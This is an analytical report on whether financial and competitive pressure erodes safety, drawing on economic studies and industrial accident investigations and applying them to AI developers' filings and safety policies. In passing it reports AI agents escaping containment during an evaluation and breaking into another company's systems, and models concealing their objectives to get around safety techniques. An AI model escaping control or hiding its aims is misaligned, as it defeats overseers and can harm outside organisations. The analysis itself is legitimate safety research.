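Investors compare a listed company's quarterly profits with analysts' forecasts, and even a narrow miss can sharply lower the share price. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), eBay's share price fell 22% when it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or just beat their earnings forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Their data consisted of 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared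 with one in 27 elsewhere, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. The injury rate was therefore roughly 12% higher, or about five extra injuries per 1,000 workers.

Bad management doesn't explain this pattern well, because it should make injuries most common at companies that missed their forecasts. Injuries were instead most common at companies that had probably made a special effort to meet their forecasts. Caskey and Ozel found that these companies gave employees heavier workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which managers can reduce at short notice. This is close to what Stein's model predicts, but the study can't show that any particular manager decided to take a risk with safety to reach a forecast.

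Takeovers by private equity firms let researchers separate the effects of debt from those of shareholder pressure, at least partly. These firms buy companies largely with borrowed money, which the acquired company usually has to repay. If the company was listed, the buyer also takes it off the stock market, which ends quarterly pressure from analysts even as the company's debt rises.

Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw studied such takeovers in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021) and found that injury rates fell by a large amount after private equity firms bought listed companies, and stayed lower. This is the clearest evidence against a simple rule that more debt means less safety. Their explanation was that the companies no longer had to satisfy the stock market in the short term. The new owners may also have managed the companies better or moved dangerous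 work elsewhere. Whatever the cause, it lowered injury rates by more than any amount the debt raised them.

The results were much worse in nursing homes. Atul Gupta and colleagues, in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), studied patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Homes owned by private equity firms attracted healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made them look safer than they were. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the distance from each patient's home to the nearest nursing homes of each kind, because people tend to choose a nursing home nearby and where they live has little to do with how ill they are. Among short-stay patients whose choice depended on distance, private equity ownership raised deaths by about 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined.

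Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of the whole change in ownership, which includes debt, new managers and stronger incentives to make a profit, so their study doesn't show how much of the 11% came from debt. The contrast with injury rates may reflect who could notice the harm and respond. A frail patient on a short stay can rarely judge the quality of care or move elsewhere, and the public insurer pays much of the bill. Private equity owners also have to sell their companies within a few years, and a factory with frequent injuries costs its owner money in compensation and lost work.

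There is less evidence on whether financial pressure makes companies release products sooner. *Barbarians at the Store* (2019) found that consumer goods companies bought by private equity firms offered 11% more varieties than similar companies, introduced and dropped products more quickly, and sold them in 25% more stores. This supports the claim that a change of finances and ownership can speed up launches, but debt may not have been the cause, because the new owners also brought expertise and contacts with retailers. The study examined variety and prices but not product safety.

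### Airline accidents

Of these measures, airline accidents are most like a serious AI failure, since both are rare and can kill people who had no part in the decision. Economists' results on airline accidents are also some of their least certain.

Devra Golbe, in *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986), found no clear evidence that less profitable airlines had more accidents. Nancy Rose used a longer record in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), covering 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She found that lower profits were associated with higher rates of accidents and of less serious incidents, particularly at the smaller airlines. The reason for the difference is hard to establish, because small airlines may have less money in reserve but also fly different aircraft and routes.

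Both economists studied profits. A less profitable company doesn't necessarily owe more, so neither result directly tests the effect of debt.

These studies may disagree mostly because there were so few accidents. Suppose healthy airlines have two accidents per million flights and struggling ones have 20% more, or 2.4. An economist would need records of more than 200 million flights by each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. American airlines made only several million flights a year in the 1980s. Golbe could have missed a real effect of this size, so her result is weak evidence that finances don't affect safety. The research on injuries is more conclusive because it needs far fewer observations. Detecting the difference between one injury in 24 workers and one in 27 takes only about 28,000 workers in each group, if their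 injuries are independent.

### How far the findings apply to AI developers

The studies with clear numbers found effects of similar size: 8% to 9% more empty shelves, 12% more injuries and 11% more deaths. These estimates are probably somewhat too high, because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. There is also no reason to expect an AI developer to respond in the same proportion as a supermarket. The direction of the effect is more likely than its size to hold for AI developers, but only for those in the same circumstances as the companies studied.

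Debt itself is the least useful of those circumstances, because the standard measure, debt divided by assets, leaves out most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay. A study of developers would need to compare the payments due with the money available to make them. The crisis test in the recall study and the study of French exporters come closest to this.

| Study | Condition linked to worse quality or safety | Anthropic in late 2026 | OpenAI in late 2026 |
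|---|---|---|---|
| Bernini and colleagues | Debt without enough internal resources for current expenses | Well over $200bn available | Spends more than it earns, but held over $130bn in September |
| Kini and colleagues | Debt due when credit dries up | About $71bn of commitments due in the first year | Due dates not public; needs close to $120bn more by 2030 |
| Caskey and Ozel | Only just meeting analysts' forecasts | Possible since it listed in November | Not before it lists, in 2027 at the earliest |
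| Charles and colleagues | Booming demand | More customers than it can serve | Run rate flat from September to November |

On this evidence, Anthropic's debts and contracts should have had little effect on its safety work in 2026. The mining study gives more cause for concern, since Anthropic has the same reason to keep producing as a mine in a boom. By listing its shares, Anthropic has also exposed itself to the quarterly pressure that Caskey and Ozel studied, which private equity takeovers removed from other listed companies. Its founders' voting control may protect it somewhat, but won't stop the share price from falling after a bad quarter.

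OpenAI is more exposed, because if investors stopped funding it while its payments were rising, it would resemble the companies whose debts came due during the financial crisis.

Debt could affect AI testing more than it affected the safety spending in these studies. Workers and shoppers deal with a company regularly and can leave, sue or complain, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Outsiders also see less of a developer's testing than an inspector sees of a factory. But the effect could also be smaller, because an accident at an AI developer attracts far more attention than an empty supermarket shelf, and a frontier developer has much more future business to lose than a supermarket did in the 1980s.

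There have been too few launches for a similar study of AI developers to settle the matter yet. If 10% of launches normally led to a serious public failure and financial pressure raised this to 15%, a researcher would need nearly 700 launches by developers under pressure, and as many by others, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing time would be easier to study. If tests usually lasted 30 days, with a standard deviation of 10 days, and pressure shortened them by five days, about 63 launches in each group would be enough. A handful of developers could not provide even that many quickly, and they would all have to publish when testing started and finished.

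## Accident investigations that traced failures to financial pressure

Statistical studies can show that safety gets worse when money is short, but they rarely show why someone skipped a particular precaution. Accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct such a decision, because they read internal records, question staff and test the wreckage. Four well-documented accidents involved different kinds of pressure. A small railway made a cheap repair, a profitable oil company cut its budgets, an aircraft maker hurried to answer a competitor, and a government agency tried to keep to a launch schedule.

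### A cheap engine repair at Lac-Mégantic

On July 6, 2013, a parked train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway, a company with about 170 employees, operated the train.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* traces a locomotive fire to an engine repair made eight months earlier. The engine had failed, and a standard repair would have taken a lot of time and money. The railway wanted the locomotive back because traffic was growing. Its workshop used a cheaper method, with a material that was too weak for the job. The material gave way, and oil collected in the engine and caught fire shortly after the driver had parked the train for the night and left.

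Firefighters shut off the engine to put out the fire, as the railway's instructions required. But the engine also supplied air to the locomotives' brakes, and nobody started another one. Holding the train on the slope took about 146,700 pounds of braking force. At first the hand brakes supplied 48,600 pounds and the air brakes 215,500, which was more than enough. About an hour later, leaking air had reduced the air brakes' force to 97,400 pounds and the total to 146,000, and the train began to roll.

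The cheap repair would not have caused the disaster by itself. The driver had set seven hand brakes, and the Board calculated that 12 to 18 on the tank cars would have held the train without air brakes. Even the nine required by the company's own chart would have been too few. The rules also required drivers to test whether the hand brakes could hold the train alone. This driver left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so the train stayed still even though the hand brakes were too weak to hold it. Some of his colleagues tested their trains the same way, and nothing had gone wrong because crews always left a locomotive running.

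The Board found other signs that the company was short of money. In 2009 the regulator, Transport Canada, complained that the railway invested too little in maintaining its infrastructure. By 2013 the track was in such poor condition that trains had to run at 25 miles an hour or less on a line built for 40. But the Board considered the major factor in the derailment to be the speed of the runaway train, which reached the curve in the town at 65 miles an hour.

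The railway had also begun running trains with one driver and no conductor. After examining this change closely, the Board could not conclude that it contributed to the accident, although it looks like a way to save wages at the expense of safety. The driver would probably have done the brake test wrongly even with a colleague beside him, and nobody can know whether a colleague would have dealt with the smoking engine differently. The Board did criticize how the railway made the change, since some drivers' training was only a short briefing in a manager's office.

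The Board identified 18 factors in the disaster, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Lax safety, infrequent audits among 18 factors that led to Lac-Megantic disaster*. Oversight was weak inside and outside the company. Supervisors had not checked any Canadian employee's hand brake test since 2009. Transport Canada's regional staff doubted that the railway was fit to run one-person trains, but no rule required the department's approval.

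The railway resembled the companies in Shavell's account, which cannot pay for the harm they cause. Its Canadian traffic in dangerous goods grew by 280% between 2011 and 2012, almost entirely because of crude oil, yet it did not increase its liability insurance. The agency responsible for checking that insurance did not know about the change in traffic. After the derailment, all work at the site stopped for several hours because of doubts that the railway could pay for the emergency response, and oil flowed back into areas that crews had already made safe. The railway sought bankruptcy protection the following month. These events show how small the company's resources were compared with the harm it could do, though they don't prove that its managers took more risks because others would bear the losses.

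### Budget cuts at Texas City

BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world when its refinery in Texas City exploded on March 23, 2005, killing 15 people and injuring 180. During the restart of a processing unit, flammable liquid poured out of a tower and into a blowdown drum, a disposal vessel with a chimney open to the air. The drum overflowed, and the liquid shot out of the chimney and exploded. All 15 victims were in or near trailers close to the drum, according to Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007).

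The drum is the clearest link between the explosion and BP's budget. It dated from the 1950s, and attempts to replace it had failed because of the cost, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*. After BP merged with the oil company Amoco in 1999, its chief executive, John Browne, ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries, although much of the equipment at Texas City was in disrepair. Afterwards, the refinery had fewer operators, a smaller training budget and worse maintenance. In late 2004, executives set a "challenge" to cut another 25% in 2005. The explosion came less than three months into 2005, so the earlier cuts probably contributed more to it.

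The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), which investigates industrial accidents, blamed an explosion at a BP refinery on "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation". Its chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP had made cost cuts that affected maintenance and safety, and had ignored warnings from earlier incidents, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The board's full report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), also lists human factors and regulatory oversight among its key issues. BP agreed that the accident was preventable but disputed that budget cuts had made the refinery less safe. Some of the neglect began before BP owned the refinery, since investigators traced the cost-cutting back to Amoco in the 1990s, according to EHS Today's *CSB*.

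BP could have replaced the drum and still paid every creditor, so Texas City fits Stein's model of hidden cuts better than the theories about debt. But in Stein's model, managers know what they are giving up. According to Process Engineering, BP's executives made their cuts without assessing the effect on safety, so they may never have known how much the cuts would increase the risk. The Board recommended that regulators require refineries and chemical plants to assess safety effects before budget cuts, mergers and reorganizations. A similar rule for AI developers would require an assessment before a cut to the testing budget as well as before a launch.

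### The 737 MAX and a competitor's new plane

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces the plane's design to the decision by Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, to offer a new model, the A320neo. Boeing could respond with a new aircraft or modify its existing 737. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and regulators could certify the result as a variant of a plane pilots already knew, which would spare airlines the cost of simulator training.

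The MAX had larger engines than the 737 was designed for, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the plane pitched up too steeply. MCAS was at first a minor system that would rarely activate, but during development Boeing gave it more power over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it.

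Congressional investigators also found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. Anthropic's notes with Broadcom also impose an automatic cost for missing a condition, but that condition concerns revenue. Boeing's contract was more dangerous because it gave the company a direct financial reason to describe its changes to the plane as too minor to need extra training.

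Weak oversight allowed those choices. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

Some critics also blame Boeing's shareholders, since the company spent tens of billions of dollars buying back its own shares in the years before the crashes. Boeing could therefore have afforded a second sensor, but the spending does not show that shareholders' demands influenced the design of MCAS. Barkett and colleagues attribute the compromises to competition with Airbus.

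### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

NASA, the American space agency, had a schedule to keep when it launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, though it had no shareholders or lenders to satisfy. The schedule had already slipped several times. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued for a delay because the forecast was below freezing and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

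The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had dropped their objection to launching in order to accommodate NASA, a major customer. NASA could take its business elsewhere, so Thiokol had a financial reason to agree even though no payment was due.

In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger and called the process behind it the normalization of deviance. Engineers had seen O-ring erosion on earlier flights and recorded it openly. But each flight came back safely, and people at NASA and Thiokol took each safe return as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. They came to expect erosion that would once have been a reason to stop flying. By January 1986, the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove that it was safe.

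The 24 successful shuttle missions before the Challenger disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row. At 95% confidence, 24 successes rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight. Even that assumes every flight took place in similar conditions, and the morning of the Challenger launch was unusually cold. An AI developer faces the same difficulty when each model is more capable than the last, because earlier releases without a serious accident took place under easier conditions.

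Vaughan rejected the idea that the managers were "amoral calculators" who weighed the cost of a precaution against the harm and knowingly chose to save the money. She concluded that those who approved the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe. If she is right, financial pressure could affect an AI developer's release without any executive writing a message that trades safety for revenue. The developer's internal records might instead show people accepting a test result that would have worried them a year earlier. The lack of an incriminating message is therefore only weak evidence that financial pressure had no influence.

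The Transportation Safety Board of Canada described a similar process in its Lac-Mégantic investigation, one that doesn't require bad intent. It explained that workers adapt rules that they find inefficient or don't understand, and that the adaptation spreads if nothing bad happens. The railway's managers never examined the practice of leaving trains on the main line overnight, partly because it had never caused an accident.

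### Applying the idea to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues, writing in September 2026, argue that AI developers already show the four conditions that let organizations normalize deviance.

| Condition | What it means | Evidence offered about AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who want to delay must justify themselves | Competition between developers and between the United States and China |
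| False assurance from success | The absence of a disaster passes for proof of safety | Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof that a model is safe |
| Structural secrecy | Warnings don't reach people who can act on them | Safety researchers resigned and complained that products came first |
| Erosion of independent oversight | The overseer comes to depend on the company | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks |

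They also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their containment during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a developer's safeguards can fail, but supporting the theory would also require evidence that earlier successes had made OpenAI complacent.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the resignations and the changes to safety frameworks would also occur if developers were learning and adapting in difficult conditions, and they warn that "consistency is not proof". They add that AI developers employ large safety teams and discuss such risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They doubt that awareness is enough, since people at Thiokol also knew about the O-ring problem. But they admit that this is hard to verify, and that investigators can measure the erosion of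 a seal much more easily than a flaw in a model.

They do propose a way to tell learning from the normalization of risk. A developer is probably learning if it loosens a safety rule after finding that a test failed to predict real problems, and probably normalizing risk if it loosens rules whenever a competitor launches a model. The same method could test for financial pressure by checking whether rules loosen before large payments or funding rounds. Their argument concerns competition, and they offer no evidence that debt or compute contracts affect safety.

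### What studies of failures leave out

Accident reports alone can't show whether financial pressure raises the risk of accidents, because they leave out companies that faced the same pressure and had none. Suppose 10 of 1,000 companies have a serious accident, and investigators find severe budget cuts at six of the 10. If 600 of the 1,000 companies had made similar cuts, the accident rate was 1% with or without them. If only 200 had, the rate was 3% with cuts and 0.5% without, or six times as high. The accident reports would be identical in both cases. The studies of recalls and injuries avoid this problem because they include companies where nothing went wrong.

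Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how deviance becomes normalized but not how often this ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalized deviance in every industry it examined, from oil to healthcare. If it is that common, most organizations where it occurs presumably avoid a catastrophe, at least for a long time.

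Hindsight also introduces bias. A refinery makes many spending decisions a year, and most look reasonable at the time. After a drum overflows and people die, the decision not to replace it stands out. Merritt called the Texas City explosion "the inevitable result of a series of actions", but the refinery had operated for years after the first cuts, and nobody could have predicted which piece of old equipment would fail. Financial explanations are especially tempting because almost every company has cut a budget at some point, so an investigator who looks for a cut will usually find one.

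Investigators can guard against this by asking what would have happened without the suspected cause. The Canadian investigators did so when they declined to blame one-person crews. At Texas City, comparing the refinery with BP's others would help, because Browne's order applied to them too. If maintenance got worse at all of them, the order was probably the cause, but if it got worse only at Texas City, local management would be a more likely explanation.

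Accident reports almost never include cases in which a developer was under pressure and someone delayed a launch anyway. Reports of near misses can fill part of this gap. American aviation has an anonymous system through which crews can report dangerous events that did not end in a crash, and Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Such a system would capture these delayed launches if it also collected information about deadlines and budgets.

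### The mechanisms that recurred

| Mechanism | Lac-Mégantic | Texas City | 737 MAX | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred or avoided spending | Cheap engine repair and worn track | Old blowdown drum, less training and maintenance | Modified an old design and avoided simulator training | No clear example |
| Dates and targets | Locomotive needed for growing traffic | Yearly savings target | Race to answer Airbus | Launch schedule that had already slipped |
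| Overruled engineers | No clear example | Failed attempts to replace the drum | FAA managers overruled FAA engineers | Managers overruled Thiokol's engineers |
| Weak oversight | Too few audits, and no power to approve one-person trains | Too few inspections | Boeing staff did the regulator's work | Safety engineers reported to managers who were under pressure to launch |

Of these factors, only weak oversight clearly occurred in all four cases. Companies deferred or avoided spending in three of them, and managers clearly overruled engineers in two. Truly fixed dates were less common than the term "schedule pressure" suggests. NASA, for example, could have waited for warmer weather and had postponed launches before.

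Debt is a plausible cause only at Lac-Mégantic, since BP and Boeing could easily pay their creditors and NASA had none. Even at Lac-Mégantic, the Board attributed the cheap repair to the cost and time of a proper one and to growing traffic, and did not mention a loan payment. The railway went bankrupt after the disaster, so its bankruptcy is weak evidence of how much debt had strained it beforehand.

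## What developers' filings, policies and employees say about the pressure

Outsiders rarely have access to an AI developer's internal records, so the evidence about its motives comes mainly from its statements to investors, its safety policies, and its employees' public comments. Developers and their employees blame competition in most of these statements and the pursuit of revenue in some, but they hardly ever mention debt.

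### How to read a prospectus

Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose what could hurt the investment, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains. These disclosures, called risk factors, are legal warnings about what could happen. They make it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company hid a danger, so lawyers have good reason to include everything. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, considers sprawling lists of risks common, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If Anthropic warns that it might release a model before its safeguards are ready, the warning is not evidence that it has done so.

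A prospectus also describes the company's current business, and investors can sue if that description is false, so those passages deserve more weight than the warnings.

The need to sell shares may also have made Anthropic sound less cautious than it is. The blogger thezvi thought the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to look as normal as possible. A promise to give up some growth would not have helped it sell shares to investors who were paying for that growth.

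### New models and revenue

In a draft IPO prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). It also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". So it explained its frequent releases by the need to keep up with other developers, not by its payments to suppliers.

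The figure of more than 80% of a quarter's revenue from models under six months old overstates the cost of delaying a release. Suppose a customer spends $100 a month on an old model and switches to a new one on release day, still spending $100. All $100 now comes from the new model, but the launch has added no revenue. If Anthropic had launched a month later, it would have lost money only if the customer would have spent more on the new model or left for a competitor while waiting. The cost of a delay therefore depends heavily on what competitors are selling at the time.

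Frequent releases evidently didn't protect Anthropic from a rival with a better product in 2026. Its revenue rose by 145% in the second quarter and by about 47% in the third. thezvi attributed the slowdown partly to customers who disliked three successive Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though others blamed the season.

Anthropic's prospectus supports the claim that fixed obligations create pressure to grow revenue, the first step in the argument that they lead to hasty releases. The company warned that slower growth could strain its liquidity and make default on its financing agreements more likely, because customers pay by use while many infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit. Management also said the company must expand revenue rapidly to generate the cash for its commitments, Financial Express reported. But Anthropic has more than $200 billion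 available after its share sale, so it depends more on years of growth than on the date of any particular launch.

Anthropic told investors that training runs can last weeks or months and that there is "no guarantee" any of them will succeed. After a failed run, the next model would arrive late while the payments continued, and executives might for a while be less willing to accept a further delay for testing. Anthropic's warning concerns lost money and time; the effect on testing is an inference.

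Yeni Şafak quotes Anthropic as warning that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors "that do not adopt similar constraints". On thezvi's reading, the company went further and claimed that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. If executives believe this, more cash would not remove their reason to hurry, and they might even spend it on moving faster.

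### Less time for tests that are getting harder

Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Since AI now does some of the company's research, progress could also move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News. In this warning, the lack of time comes from faster research rather than from creditors. But Anthropic could hold back a finished model until the tests caught up, and it didn't explain in the warning what would prevent it from doing so.

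Each test may also reveal less. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic said that its ability to measure their alignment (how well their aims match those their developer intended) "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Models also do a growing share of Anthropic's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to expose it. Developers may discover some unexpected capabilities only after release, once they have caused a serious incident. A developer that kept the same interval between releases would therefore know less about each new model than about the one before.

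Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Shavell expected insurers to give their clients an incentive to take care by monitoring them, but that incentive would then be missing for such accidents.

Anthropic warned that a serious accident at any developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm. This shared risk weakens each developer's financial incentive to be careful. A developer pays for its own tests, but its rivals also benefit when those tests prevent an accident, and it is also harmed by accidents its tests could not have prevented.

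Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI, but that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. This uncertainty makes a safety budget harder to justify when it competes with spending whose return the company can calculate.

### How much Anthropic spends on safety

Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose what the company spends on safety research, according to Wang and Soni. The company called the work "resource-intensive" and said it must divide limited funds between computing, expensive staff and safety. In September 2026 it separately disclosed that safety work had received about 6% of its research computing during one sample week that July.

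Safety work's share of all Anthropic's computing is probably lower. If serving customers took 27% of the total, the upper limit for the first half of the year, and everything else counted as research, safety work used about 4.4%. But much safety work is people writing tasks and reading transcripts, which takes little computing, so a small share of computing doesn't prove that the effort was small. The percentage also doesn't show how much of the safety work was pre-release testing.

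A single week of data can't show whether financial pressure reduced safety research's share of research computing. A longer record could also mislead, because the share can fall while the work grows. If safety research rose from 6 units of computing to 9 while all research rose from 100 to 200, its share would fall from 6% to 4.5%. It would be most useful to compare weeks when Anthropic had spare machines with weeks when customers wanted more than it could serve.

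In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. That 20% isn't comparable to Anthropic's 6%, because it was a share of a fixed stock from 2023, which would be a small part of what OpenAI uses now. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had not yet signed most of its large compute contracts, so a shortage of machines or a preference for products explains these struggles better than fixed payments do.

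### What SpaceX and OpenAI have told investors

SpaceX used about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus for risk factors, while Anthropic used roughly 80 of 261 in its September draft. The difference is striking because SpaceX had to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. But page counts don't show how candid a company is, since it could describe a conflict between launch dates and testing honestly in one sentence or obscure it in 90 pages.

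OpenAI has not published a prospectus. For years it warned investors that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and that its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. In December 2024 the company, which had previously capped investors' profits, said it needed a different structure because investors supplying as much capital as it now required wanted "conventional equity".

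This is an unusually direct admission that the need for money changed how a developer governs itself. Former employees and others objected, and OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The October 2025 restructuring removed the profit caps but left a nonprofit foundation in control. Investors therefore got part of what they wanted, though nothing in the episode shows that they asked for faster launches or shorter tests.

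### Two safety policies that refer to competitors

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic firmly pledged not to train a more capable model until it could guarantee adequate safeguards for it, according to Memorandum. Version 3.0, adopted on February 24, 2026, removed the pledge. According to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced it with safety goals that the company calls ambitious but nonbinding, along with recurring risk reports and outside review in certain cases. Anthropic also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

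Anthropic will now consider a pause only if it is leading the frontier and there is a material risk of catastrophe. Memorandum reported that independent evaluators considered this standard much harder to meet. If Anthropic were in second place and could not adequately safeguard its next model, the old pledge would have required it to stop training, but the new conditions allow it to continue however great the risk.

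Anthropic cited competition as its reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new conditions resemble the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead allows.

Anthropic may also have had a financial reason for the change. It raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion, and a binding promise to stop training could have worried investors. But the company wasn't short of cash after that round, and it took on most of its compute obligations later, so existing contracts are a weak explanation. Executives may have been thinking about future contracts, because a pause under the old pledge could have left Anthropic paying for training capacity it had promised not to use. Correspondence with investors and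 suppliers from that winter would help settle the question.

In a June 2026 report on AI systems that build their successors, the company again proposed to pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. thezvi found a similar position in the prospectus, where Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators but left slowing down to the industry as a whole. Anthropic has still waited on its own at least once, since the prospectus disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

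In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

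The clause covers only a narrow kind of competition. It gives OpenAI no grounds to change anything if a rival launches a well-protected model or if OpenAI is short of revenue. It also applies to safeguards, not the length of testing, so it wouldn't explain a shortened test.

Google said in February 2025 that the measures in its framework might protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. Google can pay its bills from advertising, so the fear that acting alone achieves little is not limited to developers with large debts or few reserves.

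All these explanations come from the companies themselves, and blaming a competitor is more comfortable than blaming money, because it presents the decision as a necessity rather than a choice made to satisfy investors. The policies' failure to mention financial reasons is therefore weaker evidence than their mention of competitive ones.

### A call to slow down and a launch ten days later

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company said its call applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, not to current ones, and that it expects such models may soon be possible to train. It considers present safety measures inadequate for them.

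The explanation is consistent, but it allows Anthropic to keep releasing the models that earn its revenue. Reuters described Opus 5.5 as a response to the success of GPT-6 Astra, so competition is the most likely reason for the timing. Anthropic was also about to go public, so it had a financial reason to regain customers that autumn.

Shares in AI companies fell sharply after Amodei's essay, Dagens PS reported. Investors evidently thought that slower progress would cost them money, and Anthropic now has its own share price, which could fall the next time he calls for a slowdown. Some analysts told Reuters that no leading developer would slow down if that risked giving rivals an advantage while valuations could change with each release. On that account, competition and shareholders' expectations reinforce each other, because investors judge a developer partly by whether its newest model beats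 the others.

### What employees have said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, months after joining because of its reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. He also wrote that developers were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still works at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%. That estimate doesn't show what causes any haste.

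Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a similar argument in January 2025, writing that even a developer that wanted to act responsibly could face rivals that cut corners to catch up.

When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". A company may put products first because a rival is close, because it needs revenue or because its staff enjoy building them, and Leike's statement doesn't show which applied at OpenAI. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

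In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter stating that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked for protection for staff who raise concerns. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing safe systems and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The letter is more about oversight than release dates, but oversight would reveal whether a company had shortened a test.

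Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026 as it began to test advertisements in ChatGPT, came closest to describing pressure from costs. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and that advertising could be an important revenue source, but she worried that the advertising business would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules later. OpenAI has said that advertisements do not influence the chatbot's answers. Her objection concerns how OpenAI earns money and is not evidence that the company tests less.

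Anthropic responds to its critics by citing its record, which Amodei, quoted by Observer, says shows "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". But the company has so far succeeded while investors were eager to fund it, so its record doesn't yet show what it would do if they weren't.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, was shocked by the posts from Anthropic's researchers but suspected that some of the warnings were marketing ahead of the stock market listings. Talk of existential risk has helped Anthropic stand out, as The State of AI argued. Marketing is a poor explanation for a researcher's resignation, though it might explain a company's statements.

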